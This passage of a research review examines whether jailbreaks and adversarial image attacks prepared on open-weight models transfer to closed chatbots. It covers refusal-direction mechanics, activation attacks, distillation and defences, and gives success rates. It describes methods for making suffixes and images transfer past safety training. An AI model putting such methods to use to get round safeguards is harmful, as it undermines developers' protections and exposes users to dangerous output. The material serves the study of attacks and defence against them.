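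In another variation, they used an undefended copy of the model as the anchor. For Vicuna, this reduced the success of attacks from other models more than any of the three different anchors did. Moving the model away from its undefended copy may also move it away from other models, or it may just disturb the features that attacks rely on.

The defence also worked without transfer. Wertheizer and colleagues developed five kinds of attack directly on the five defended models, using full access to their weights. Compared with the same attacks on the undefended versions, success fell in 21 of the 25 combinations of attack and model and rose in none. Lower similarity cannot explain this improvement, because the source and the target were the same model. The training must have made the models harder to jailbreak in general, which would also make them resist attacks developed on other models.

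The defence therefore adds little support to the claim that similarity causes transfer, though it does not refute it, because at least one other cause is sufficient to explain the fall in transfer. A cleaner experiment would change a model's similarity to the source while keeping its resistance to direct attack constant. The imitation experiment by Angell and colleagues comes closer to this because it changed only the surrogate, not the target.

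### Properties of the attack itself

A similarity score has one value for each pair of models, so it cannot explain why one jailbreak transfers between them and another does not. To explain such differences, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied how individual adversarial suffixes affect a model's activations in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*.

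Their analysis relies on the "refusal direction". Earlier research on several open-weight models, which Angell and colleagues also use, found that much of a model's tendency to refuse lies along a single direction in its activations. Removing that direction makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

Ball and colleagues found three properties that correlated strongly with transfer across many settings. The first is how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without a suffix. The second is how far the suffix pushes the activations away from that direction, and the third is how much the suffix changes the activations in directions at right angles to refusal. Similarity in meaning between requests was only weakly related to transfer. Ball and colleagues also used these findings to make attacks more successful, which suggests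 that the properties are more than a by-product of success.

A simplified calculation shows why the first two properties would matter. Let *h* be the activations for a request, *d* the change that a suffix causes, and *r* the refusal direction, with length 1. The signal to refuse is then:

(*h* + *d*) · *r* = *h* · *r* + *d* · *r*

Suppose the target refuses whenever this signal exceeds 1. A borderline request starts at 1.5 and a flagrant one at 3. A suffix that lowers the signal by 1.2 on the source might have half that effect on the target, because the two models differ. The borderline request then drops to 0.9 and gets through, but the flagrant one drops only to 2.4 and is still refused. A suffix that lowers the signal by 5 on the source would lower it by 2.5 on the target, which is enough to get both requests through. Similarly, image attacks that go well past the source's decision boundary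 are more likely to cross the target's.

This helps explain why a suffix's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. The suffix loses less of that strength when the two models register it in similar ways and have similar refusal directions. The similarity that matters is in how the models process harmful requests with odd strings attached, and agreement about which harmless instructions are alike is at best an indirect sign of it. By the same calculation, the target's developer can resist the attack, whatever the source model, by making harmful requests trigger refusal more strongly or by lowering the threshold for refusing. Lowering the threshold would produce over-refusal, much as happened to Mistral in the defence without the push.

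Other kinds of jailbreak may work partly in the same way as suffixes. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce how harmful a request appears in a model's activations. A correction derived from one type of jailbreak also made other, quite different types less effective. This evidence is about what happens inside a model, so it doesn't establish that two models share the mechanism.

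### How much similarity matters

Angell and colleagues and Wertheizer and colleagues measured different things, which could explain why they seem to disagree about models from different families. The AUROC measures how well success on the source model identifies the prompts most likely to succeed on the target, while the transfer rate measures how many succeed. If the two models are alike but the target is much better defended, success on the source could be an excellent guide to the few attacks that work on the target, even with a transfer rate close to zero.

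The evidence suggests that a surrogate is probably more useful the more closely it resembles its target. This is clearest for near copies and for models trained to imitate the target. But how often attacks succeed depends more on the target's resistance to them than on similarity. Transfer increases with similarity only if that resistance stays the same, and developers are trying to improve it. Convergence could therefore make open-weight models better surrogates even as fewer of the attacks prepared on them work.

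It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the most capable chatbots, because none of the comparisons includes a closed frontier model. The 20 models that Angell and colleagues tested have at most 70 billion parameters, process only text and share the same basic design, without the specialised sub-networks called mixtures of experts. Most of the models that Wertheizer and colleagues compared are smaller and older than these, and some had little safety training. Angell said that optimised suffixes, the only attack used in the *AnchorRep* comparison of model families, no longer work well on most current models.

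Outsiders could carry out half of the missing test. They could prepare attacks on many open-weight models from different developers, try them all on one closed chatbot, and see which models produced the most successful attacks. Because the target would be the same for every attack, its robustness would not distort the comparison. But only the closed model's developer could also do the other half, calculating how similar each open-weight model is to the target.

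## Which kinds of attack depend on shared representations

A jailbreak typed into a chatbot changes only the model's input. Someone with the weights can also change the activations at one layer while the model runs. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that these two kinds of attack transfer under different conditions. An input attack can transfer between models that behave alike, even if they represent the input differently. For an activation attack to transfer, the models must also encode the same information in the same numbers, which similar behaviour does not guarantee.

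Two calculators with the same functions but different wiring would show the same contrast. A key sequence that triggers a bug in one will trigger it in the other, but applying a voltage to the seventh wire in each will probably have unrelated effects.

### Two networks that behave identically

Gupta and colleagues start with a network that turns an input *x* into a representation φ(*x*), a list of *H* numbers. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If *w* is the list of weights, the output is:

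*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

A second network has the representation *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix (a linear transformation that can be undone). Its output is:

(*Q*ᵀ*w*) · (*Q*⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w* · (*QQ*⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w* · φ(*x*)

The two networks therefore give the same output for every input, so any change to the input that fools one also fools the other, whatever *Q* is.

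Now suppose the attacker adds a list of numbers *d* to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by *w* · *d* and the second's by *w* · (*Qd*). For a change of a given length, the strongest attack on the first network points along *w*. If *Q* is a rotation, perhaps combined with a reflection, it preserves lengths. The effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is then:

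*w* · (*Qw*) / |*w*|² = cos θ

Here θ is the angle between *w* and *Qw*. For example, if *H* is 2 and *Q* is a quarter turn, the attack has no effect on the second network.

If *Q* is a random rotation, the cosine is negative half the time, and the attack then pushes the second network the wrong way. The cosine's average absolute value is about √(2/(π*H*)). Several open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters have an *H* of 4,096, which gives an average of about 0.012. An attack that moved the first network's output by 100 units would typically move the second's by about one. The chance that the cosine reaches 0.1 in either direction is less than three in a billion.

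CKA and neighbour overlap both ignore rotations, so these two networks would get perfect scores on both measures, and the activation attack would still fail.

### How real models differ

The calculation assumes that the two representations differ by a random rotation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ in other ways.

Murphy and Brostow provide some support for the first assumption. The language models they studied rescale their activations to a standard length before each step that uses them. They show that anyone rewriting such a model without changing its behaviour can therefore rotate its representation, but can't stretch it more in some directions than in others. This result applies only to rewriting a single model, but they also fitted rotations between separately trained models. These rotations carried the directions for words across about 92% as well as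 the best linear map, which could also stretch and skew. When they shuffled the words before fitting, so that "otter" in one model might be paired with "train" in the other, nothing carried over.

Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations between language models and Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open-weight model that accepts images. They gave it two photographs side by side, such as two dogs, and added a rotated direction for a different object to the activations for one half. The model's output placed the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests, and in none when the rotation was shuffled.

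An attack has to change what a model does, and methods for doing that seem to transfer between models less well than methods for detecting what a model represents. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used neutral text to fit linear maps between three chat models from different developers, then transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment. Directions for detecting these concepts kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance in the new model. Directions for changing the model's behaviour kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) also reports uneven results. A transferred direction could make a model answer in some languages but not others, and directions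 for following formatting instructions worked less well.

These methods all need the internals of both models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes a map that needs only each model's final table for turning activations into words, but developers of closed models do not publish those tables either. Someone attacking a closed model would have to hope that an activation attack worked without a fitted map.

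### Activation attacks without a map

Gupta and colleagues first tested such attacks on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. They looked for a single change that would make a classifier misclassify pictures of one class as another. When they changed the pixels, the attack worked about as often on the other classifiers as on its source, or slightly less often. When they changed the activations, it worked on the source but rarely on the others, so even near-identical training had not aligned the classifiers' activations. Changes at the first layer transferred occasionally, perhaps because the classifiers had diverged less by that point.

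Preparing the activation attack on up to seven classifiers at once did not help. By the earlier formula for ensembles, extra surrogates add nothing if the cosine between any two models is zero. In 4,096 dimensions, one direction can have a cosine of about 0.38 with each of seven unrelated weight vectors, but its cosine with an eighth would typically be about 0.012. An activation attack can therefore work on every surrogate without exploiting anything that a new model shares.

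The second test used soft prompts on eight language models. In a soft prompt, the attacker directly chooses the lists of numbers that normally stand for tokens, including lists that match no token. Gupta and colleagues could try a soft prompt only on models whose lists had the same length, so they compared models within three groups. Soft prompts that jailbroke the model they were developed on had little or no effect on most of the other models in its group. However, the search for soft prompts was unstable and sometimes failed even on the model it was run on, which limits what the result can show.

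Soft prompts did transfer between variants of one model. Gupta and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model further on three datasets and saved copies along the way, for a total of 13 closely related models. Many soft prompts worked as well on the other variants as on their source. The table shows how similarly two models represented the same 100 texts. The cosine directly compares the lists of numbers the two models use to represent a text, so rotating one model's representations lowers it.

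| Pair of models | Average cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Variants of one model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 |
| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 |

As the rotation argument predicts, some independent pairs had a CKA as high as 0.99 even though their representations pointed in almost unrelated directions. The results for the variants show that activation attacks can transfer when representations line up, but not that this alignment is enough on its own, because the variants also behave very similarly and inherit most of their weights from the same ancestor.

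### Why image jailbreaks failed to transfer

Gupta and colleagues developed their account partly to explain a puzzling result from Schaeffer and colleagues, who tested more than 40 open-weight models that accept images. Most such models have a vision encoder, a language model, and a small connector that converts the encoder's output into lists of numbers the language model can use. Image jailbreaks always worked on the model they were made for but almost never on another, even one with the same vision encoder or language model.

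Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for the point at which transfer would begin. They took models that had started from identical weights and trained some of them on extra data. An image prepared on the original raised the harmfulness score of the others' answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original. In another test, they prepared an image on a model after one pass through its training data. After two more passes through the same data, the image raised the model's score only from about 30% to about 40%. Images prepared on eight close relatives of a target together brought the target's score close to the maximum, but no image transferred to one target, whose developers had trained the connector alone before training the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the way the connector passes images to the language model is critical.

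Gupta and colleagues tried text jailbreaks on 16 models from the same collection. They optimised suffixes on two models at a time, without any image, and tested them on the other 14. The success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across targets. Some targets were evidently easy to jailbreak, and adding vision to a language model may undo some of its safety training. But easy targets cannot explain why text jailbreaks transferred and image jailbreaks did not, because image jailbreaks had failed throughout the same collection.

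Gupta and colleagues' explanation is that the language model receives an image much as it receives a soft prompt, as lists of numbers that match no token. Each connector produces its own version of these lists, and no two models had similar representations of images just after the connector. When they skipped the connector and optimised its output directly on the language model, the attacks did transfer.

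The account fits these results, but it applies the distinction between inputs and activations loosely. An image is an input, and by the derivation above, an image attack would transfer perfectly between two models that computed the same function. Transfer requires the models to respond alike to the attack images, and its failure here means that these models did not, even if they describe ordinary photographs alike.

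Another possible reason, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest, is that images give a search too much freedom. There are roughly 10^100 possible short suffixes, but about 10^1,900,000 possible images at the size they used. With so many images available, a search can easily find one that exploits the quirks of one model, or of eight models together. Jailbreaking eight models at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. If this is the reason, a better search might still find images that transfer, a possibility Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out.

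More recent image jailbreaks have had some success. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, prepared a single image on one open-weight model and tried it on three small closed models. The attack succeeded on 32.3% of requests on average, compared with 20.0% with no attack. The image may not account for the whole gain, because the attack also changed the wording of the requests. On four open-weight models, average success on one set of requests was 6% with no attack, 25% with the new wording alone and 58% with both the new wording and the image.

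*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher success rates against larger models. Images prepared with an open-weight Qwen model succeeded 41.9% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.3% and 19.7% for an older image attack. The method also learns from the target's responses to earlier images, so these rates don't measure transfer alone. The requests included legal and financial advice, two of the categories with the highest success on GPT-5.6. Cui and colleagues left such topics out of one of their tests because whether an answer counts as harmful may depend on the model. Success rates for clearly dangerous requests may therefore be lower than these averages.

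### Making a model misread an image

Attackers have had much more success in changing how closed models describe images. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered photographs slightly so that a model would describe a different picture of their choosing. For example, a chatbot might describe a photograph of a train as an otter. They prepared the images on five public models and asked each closed model only to describe the image. Much as in Nie and colleagues' study, GPT-4o rated how similar the model's descriptions of the altered photograph and the chosen picture were, and an attack succeeded if the rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

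In August 2026, they tested 1,000 altered photographs on each of five closed models:

| Closed model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |
| Average | 66.7% |

The same attack averaged 75.0% on six other closed models, most of them slightly older. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) also altered images to change which object closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic recognise.

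Success rates depend heavily on the attacker's method. When Jia and colleagues tried five methods published in 2025 on the same six models, average success ranged from 0.1% to 39.7%. Testing only the weakest method would have suggested that such attacks hardly transfer, and the early failures with image jailbreaks may likewise be partly due to the methods available in 2024. Developers can also make the attack less effective by cleaning up images before the model processes them. In a smaller test on the six models, average success was 85.5% without cleaning and between 58.7% and 80.3% with it, depending on the cleaning technique.

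An attack that makes a chatbot misread an image does not have to overcome safety training, as a jailbreak does. A chatbot that describes a train as an otter is still doing what its developer trained it to do, which is to report what the picture appears to contain, and a filter for harmful text will not flag the description. The attacker also needs only a short description with the subject the attacker chose, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a whole useful answer. Misreading can still do damage, for instance if an AI agent chooses what to buy from altered product photographs.

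The derivation suggests another reason why these attacks transfer more easily. Suppose the attacker finds an altered train photograph *x*′ that the surrogate represents almost exactly as it represents an otter picture *y*, so that φ(*x*′) ≈ φ(*y*). If the target's representations are a rotated version of the surrogate's, then *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*′) ≈ *Q*⁻¹φ(*y*), and the target will also represent the two pictures almost identically. The attacker doesn't have to know the rotation, as long as pictures with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other, even when one of the pictures has been altered.

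This kind of agreement is close to what neighbour overlap measures, so convergence could make it easier to find images that several models misread. However, models that agree about otters and trains may still differ in what they refuse.

### What aligned geometry would add

An input attack transfers if both models respond to the altered input in the same way. Similar representations may cause this, but two chatbots could also represent a request quite differently and both answer it, perhaps because their safety training left the same gap.

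If models' internal geometry became aligned as well, activation attacks could also transfer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that if the convergence hypothesis is right, a single activation attack might one day work on many models. But the evidence for convergence comes mostly from measures that ignore rotations, so it does not show that the models' internal numbers are lining up. The clearest cases of aligned numbers so far come from models with a common ancestor.

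An outsider can come closest to changing a closed model's activations directly by sending it an image, which allows much finer control than text over the numbers that reach the language model. Activation-like attacks would transfer through images only if the models' connectors became aligned too, and Gupta and colleagues found no sign of such alignment in the models they compared. They did not test models that learn to process images and text together from the start, as most frontier models do.

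## How closely open-weight models resemble closed ones

Outsiders cannot compare an open-weight model's representations with those of GPT, Claude or Gemini, so the evidence that they are similar is indirect. Much of it concerns how the similarity could arise. One model may be a modified copy of another or may have learned from the other's answers. Two models with no direct connection may also have developed similar representations, as the convergence hypothesis predicts. A closed model's developer can take steps against copying and imitation but has much less control over convergence.

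### Products built on open weights

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many companies fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning they train it further on their own data. They may keep the result closed, but anyone can still download the original model. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuned models keep the original's weaknesses. They fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on five ordinary datasets covering general instructions, programming and school mathematics. They prepared jailbreaks on the original models and tried them on the fine-tuned ones. Their transfer rate is the share of all prompts that succeeded on both the original model and its fine-tuned version.

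Suffixes found by a standard search on the public model transferred to its fine-tuned versions 22% of the time on average. That is a little under half the 50% average success rate of the same search run directly on the fine-tuned models. A new attack designed for this situation averaged 76%. Further training on human preferences offered little protection. It lowered the new attack's average from 75% to 67% in a test on models fine-tuned on one of the datasets.

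These rates could be high only because the fine-tuned models were easy to jailbreak. To check whether ancestry mattered, Tan and colleagues also prepared attacks on the wrong ancestor. Attacks prepared on the right ancestor usually transferred best, but those prepared on the wrong one often had transfer rates above 60%. Using the right ancestor therefore helped an attacker but wasn't necessary. All the targets were small models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, and a commercial product would probably have more safety training.

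*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how the advantage shrinks as the surrogate becomes less closely related to the target. The team examined models that choose a robot's next movement from a camera image and an instruction. They placed a patch in the camera's view, covering 5% of the image, and measured how often one of these models, OpenVLA, completed simulated tasks.

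| Patch in the camera's view | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 68.8% |
| Random noise | 49.0% |
| Prepared on an unrelated model | 48.7% |
| Prepared on a partial relative | 43.8% |
| Prepared on the direct ancestor | 33.2% |

Even random noise disrupted the robot, so noise is the right baseline. The ancestor's patch lowered the robot's performance by 16 percentage points more than noise did, the partial relative's patch lowered it by about five points more, and the unrelated model's patch was almost no worse than noise. The partial relative had the same underlying language model as OpenVLA but a different vision encoder, so sharing a language model was not enough for strong transfer.

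Patches prepared on the ancestor had little effect on another robot model, π0.5. It completed 96.6% of tasks with no patch, 94.6% with random noise, and 92% to 94% with the ancestor's patches. This may be because its developers had changed a large share of the ancestor's weights. They had also made the model generate movements by repeatedly removing noise from a draft, which may smooth out a patch's effect. Pang and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. Patches prepared on OpenVLA with an older method did more damage, cutting π0.5's success rate to 88% or 83%, depending on the images used to prepare them. OpenVLA is not an ancestor of π0.5, but it does the same job, which seems to have mattered more than descent in this case.

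A developer can also retrain a model to stop attacks prepared on the original version from transferring to it. In *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the defender adds a set of weights, about 16 megabytes on average, to mislead anyone searching for an attack suffix. The search either stalls or tends to produce suffixes containing rare tokens that the defender can recognise. On three open-weight models, suffixes prepared on the original version worked well on it but had a measured success rate of zero on the retrained version.

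Du and colleagues do not count a jailbreak as a success if its suffix contains one of the marked tokens, so that zero may leave out attacks that worked. When they ran one type of attack directly on the retrained models, they recorded no successes by this measure, although 91 attempts had produced harmful answers. The rule probably affects suffixes from the original models less, because nothing steered the search for them towards the marked tokens. If so, light retraining can stop suffixes from transferring between two models that share nearly all their weights. Such pairs would be evidence against a simple version of the transfer premise, but Du and colleagues did not measure how similar the models' representations remained.

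Tan and colleagues tested a different defence, in which a company secretly reorders and rescales the ancestor's weights before fine-tuning, without changing any of its answers. In tests with four ancestors, this lowered the average transfer rate of their new attack from 75% to 25%. According to Gupta and colleagues' derivation, reordering and rescaling alone cannot stop an attack on the input, so the protection must come from the fine-tuning, which starts from different weights and apparently produces a different model than it otherwise would.

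Shared ancestry with an open-weight model matters most for ordinary business software. Tan and colleagues mention customer service, document processing and programming tools as common uses of Meta's Llama 3. Some services run an open-weight model without fine-tuning. For example, the research group Epoch AI lists versions of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 hosted by Fireworks and Together. An attacker can develop attacks on a copy of the model such a service runs, so only the external safeguards are unfamiliar. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models have no publicly known open-weight ancestor, so we can infer little about them from inherited weaknesses.

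### Open siblings of closed models

Some developers publish the weights of some models and keep others closed. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5 as a closed model. Google DeepMind, which also develops the closed Gemini models, released the weights of Gemma 4 31B in April 2026. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but offers others only through an interface.

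An open-weight model can quickly fall behind its developer's closed models. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and its closed GPT-5 scores 150. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 158, nearly doubling the gap in eight months. Alibaba's models were much closer. Its open-weight Qwen3-235B, from July 2025, scored 146, and its closed Qwen3-Max, from September, scored 145.

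An open-weight model and a closed model from the same developer could be alike in ways that models from different developers are not, because a developer may reuse its pretraining data, its designs and its examples of what to refuse. In the small models that Li and colleagues trained, similarity rose with the share of training data that two models had in common. Two models from the same developer might also share gaps in their safety training, which would be more useful to someone preparing a jailbreak than the other similarities. But a developer that expects outsiders to inspect a model may deliberately train it differently. Neither OpenAI nor Google publishes the full training data of its closed models, so outsiders can't tell how much those models share with the company's open-weight ones.

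### Learning from a closed model's answers

Distillation can make two models more alike even when their developers have no connection. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the dispute in 2026 was about distilling competitors' models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to its report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic said the campaigns concentrated on reasoning, programming and tool use, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within a day of its release. Just Security, a law and policy site, wrote that Google's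 security researchers had reported similar attempts to copy Gemini.

Governments took up the issue soon afterwards. In April, the White House said that foreign groups, mainly in China, were using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract the abilities of American models, as New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026) reported. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, it named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The advisory accepts distillation as a legitimate research technique, but calls these campaigns "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", as Kobie (2026) quotes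 it in *What is AI distillation?*

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The dispute is partly about what counts as theft, since nobody denies the practice is common. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 Chinese and English examples for training an open-weight Qwen model.

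Several of the companies accused of distilling Claude publish leading open-weight models, so the alleged distillation bears directly on how closely open-weight models resemble closed ones. A model that learns to answer as Claude does may also come to represent requests as Claude does. In Angell and colleagues' distillation experiment, this kind of imitation produced better surrogates. An attacker could then benefit from another company's distillation without sending the closed model any requests.

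It is hard to say how large this benefit is. In that experiment each student imitated a single teacher, whereas a commercial developer mixes answers from several models with much other data. Some rough arithmetic shows how small the imitated part might be. The computation needed to train a model is about six operations per active parameter (a weight that the model uses for a given token) per token of training text. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active parameters, took 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train:

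tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 22 × 10⁹) ≈ 36 trillion

Even 100 billion tokens of a closed model's answers would be less than 0.3% of that. But developers often use such answers late in training, when a few thousand well-chosen examples can noticeably change how a model behaves. So the share of tokens doesn't show how much imitating a closed model makes an open one resemble it.

Anthropic warns that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. An attacker can learn little about how to get past the teacher's refusals from a student that complies with harmful requests straight away. Training on harmless answers can still pass on some resistance, as it did for one of Angell and colleagues' students. Distillation campaigns aimed at programming and tool use might pass on the teacher's weaknesses in those tasks but not its refusals. Those weaknesses would matter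 for attacks on AI agents.

If several developers imitate the same closed model, their models should also become more like one another, which would reduce the benefit of using them as an ensemble. No published study has measured whether an open-weight model accused of distilling Claude or GPT is a better surrogate for the closed model than an equally capable model trained without its answers.

The closed developers are trying to prevent this kind of imitation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to train competing models. Anthropic has also built classifiers to detect coordinated accounts and requests designed to draw out a model's reasoning. It has tightened checks on educational, research and start-up accounts, and it shares warning signs with other companies. It is also developing ways to make its models' outputs less useful for training without making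 them worse for customers. The White House promised to share intelligence with American companies and develop best practices. These measures cannot remove what open-weight models have already learned.

### Models with no known connection

Of the three sources of likeness, only convergence would persist if closed developers stopped all copying and imitation. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) looked for convergence in eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families by comparing their answers and the reasons behind them. The aim was to learn when an open-weight model can be used to explain a closed one, which is close to what an attacker needs to know.

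In the main test, each model read a passage and answered a yes-or-no question about it. The researchers recorded the model's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by that of "no". They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, its log-odds are log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If removing the sentence "Otters eat fish" lowers the probability to 60%, the log-odds fall to 0.4, so that sentence contributed 1.8 to the log-odds. Two models agree on reasons if the same sentences contribute most in both.

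Chlenski and colleagues scored agreement between models by *r*², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line formula can predict from the other's. The median between open and closed models was 0.67 for answers and 0.40 for reasons, compared with 0.65 and 0.40 among open models. If closed developers' private methods had made their models very different, agreement between open and closed models should have been clearly lower than agreement among open ones.

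Chlenski and colleagues refer to six closed targets, but only three of their models came from the GPT and Gemini families. They seem to have counted three Llama models as closed because they reached them through an interface, so the results don't cleanly separate open models from closed ones. Individual pairs are easier to interpret. Llama 3.3-70B and GPT-4o, from different developers, had an *r*² of about 0.85 on answers, higher than for many pairs within the same family.

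Agreement on answers can also overstate how similar two models are. Two competent models will both give high log-odds when the correct answer is "yes" and low ones when it is "no", and this alone produces a high *r*². Across all eleven models, the median *r*² was 0.72 for answers and 0.45 for reasons. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", the medians were 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for reasons, and among those whose correct answer was "no", they were 0.41 and 0.43. Most of the apparent gap between answers and reasons therefore came from the models' shared ability to answer correctly.

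When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, median agreement on reasons fell to 0.17, while agreement on answers stayed at 0.72. This suggests that attacks that depend on exact tokens, such as optimised suffixes, may transfer poorly from open to closed models, but it is weaker evidence against the transfer of jailbreaks that work through the meaning of whole sentences.

The researchers could also examine the open models' internal representations. A sentence's contribution depends on how far its removal moves the representation, and on the cosine between that movement and the direction that separates "yes" from "no". The distances correlated strongly between models (a median *r*² of 0.84), but the cosines correlated weakly (0.20). Much the same sentences affected each model's representation, but their effects on the answer differed. A surrogate might likewise show an attacker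 which parts of a prompt will affect a closed model, but not whether they will weaken its refusal.

How well a surrogate predicts a closed model can vary widely between inputs. On the third of questions where one sentence strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing and 63% for choosing by overlapping words. On the other two-thirds, Qwen was right only 47% of the time.

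Because the tests used harmless questions and simple deletions, they don't show whether models refuse for the same reasons. Chlenski and colleagues also had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their answer probabilities aren't available. The closed models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so this indirect evidence of similarity doesn't cover current frontier models.

### The gap in capability

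Huh and colleagues found that more capable models are more alike, so open-weight models should resemble closed ones more if they are nearly as capable. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or about eight points on its index, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap between open-weight and closed models varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026, and about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, intentionally or not, so an average based on them may understate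 the gap.

A gap of several months between open-weight and closed models is small if their similarity rises gradually with capability. The gap matters more for attacks that need a skill the surrogate lacks. An attacker cannot develop a jailbreak that relies on a difficult cipher, or on a long series of agent actions, using a surrogate that is not capable of those tasks.

### Whether the likeness will last

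Closed models will probably keep inheriting similarities from open-weight ones as long as companies find it cheaper to adapt an open-weight model than to train their own. Companies can reduce the similarity with heavy retraining or defences like those of Du and colleagues. They can also hide which model they started from, which Pang and colleagues note would make their attack much harder, though an attacker might still guess the model.

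Developers need access to closed models' outputs to train open-weight models to imitate them. If the countermeasures work, future open-weight models may copy less from closed ones, and the capability gap might widen too. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms and data. If they are right, blocking access to the outputs would affect open-weight models' capabilities less than it would if the official is right.

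Similarity between independently developed models is probably the most durable kind, because developers still need to teach their models about the same world, mostly from overlapping text. Private data, new training methods, or a decision to stop publishing weights could reduce it. Meta, which built its AI reputation partly on the open-weight Llama models, released Muse Spark only through an interface in April 2026.

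Open-weight and closed models are least certain to stay similar in their safety training. This uncertainty matters more for jailbreaks than for attacks that make a model misread an image. An open-weight model could closely match a closed one in knowledge and skill but become a poor predictor of which requests the closed model refuses.

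## How often attacks from open-weight models work on closed ones

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, showed that a computer search on small open-weight models could produce jailbreaks that also worked on leading closed chatbots. They used models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families to find suffixes, which they added to 388 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests with which each closed model complied.

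| Closed model | Request alone | One suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The figures in the last column are the best known, but they assume an attacker gets four tries. For PaLM-2, Google's model at the time, the researchers also collected eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may have made it an unusually good surrogate for the GPT models. The suffixes worked on nearly half the requests with Claude 1 but hardly any with Claude 2. Low transfer rates are therefore not entirely new, and a rate can fall sharply from one version of a model to the next.

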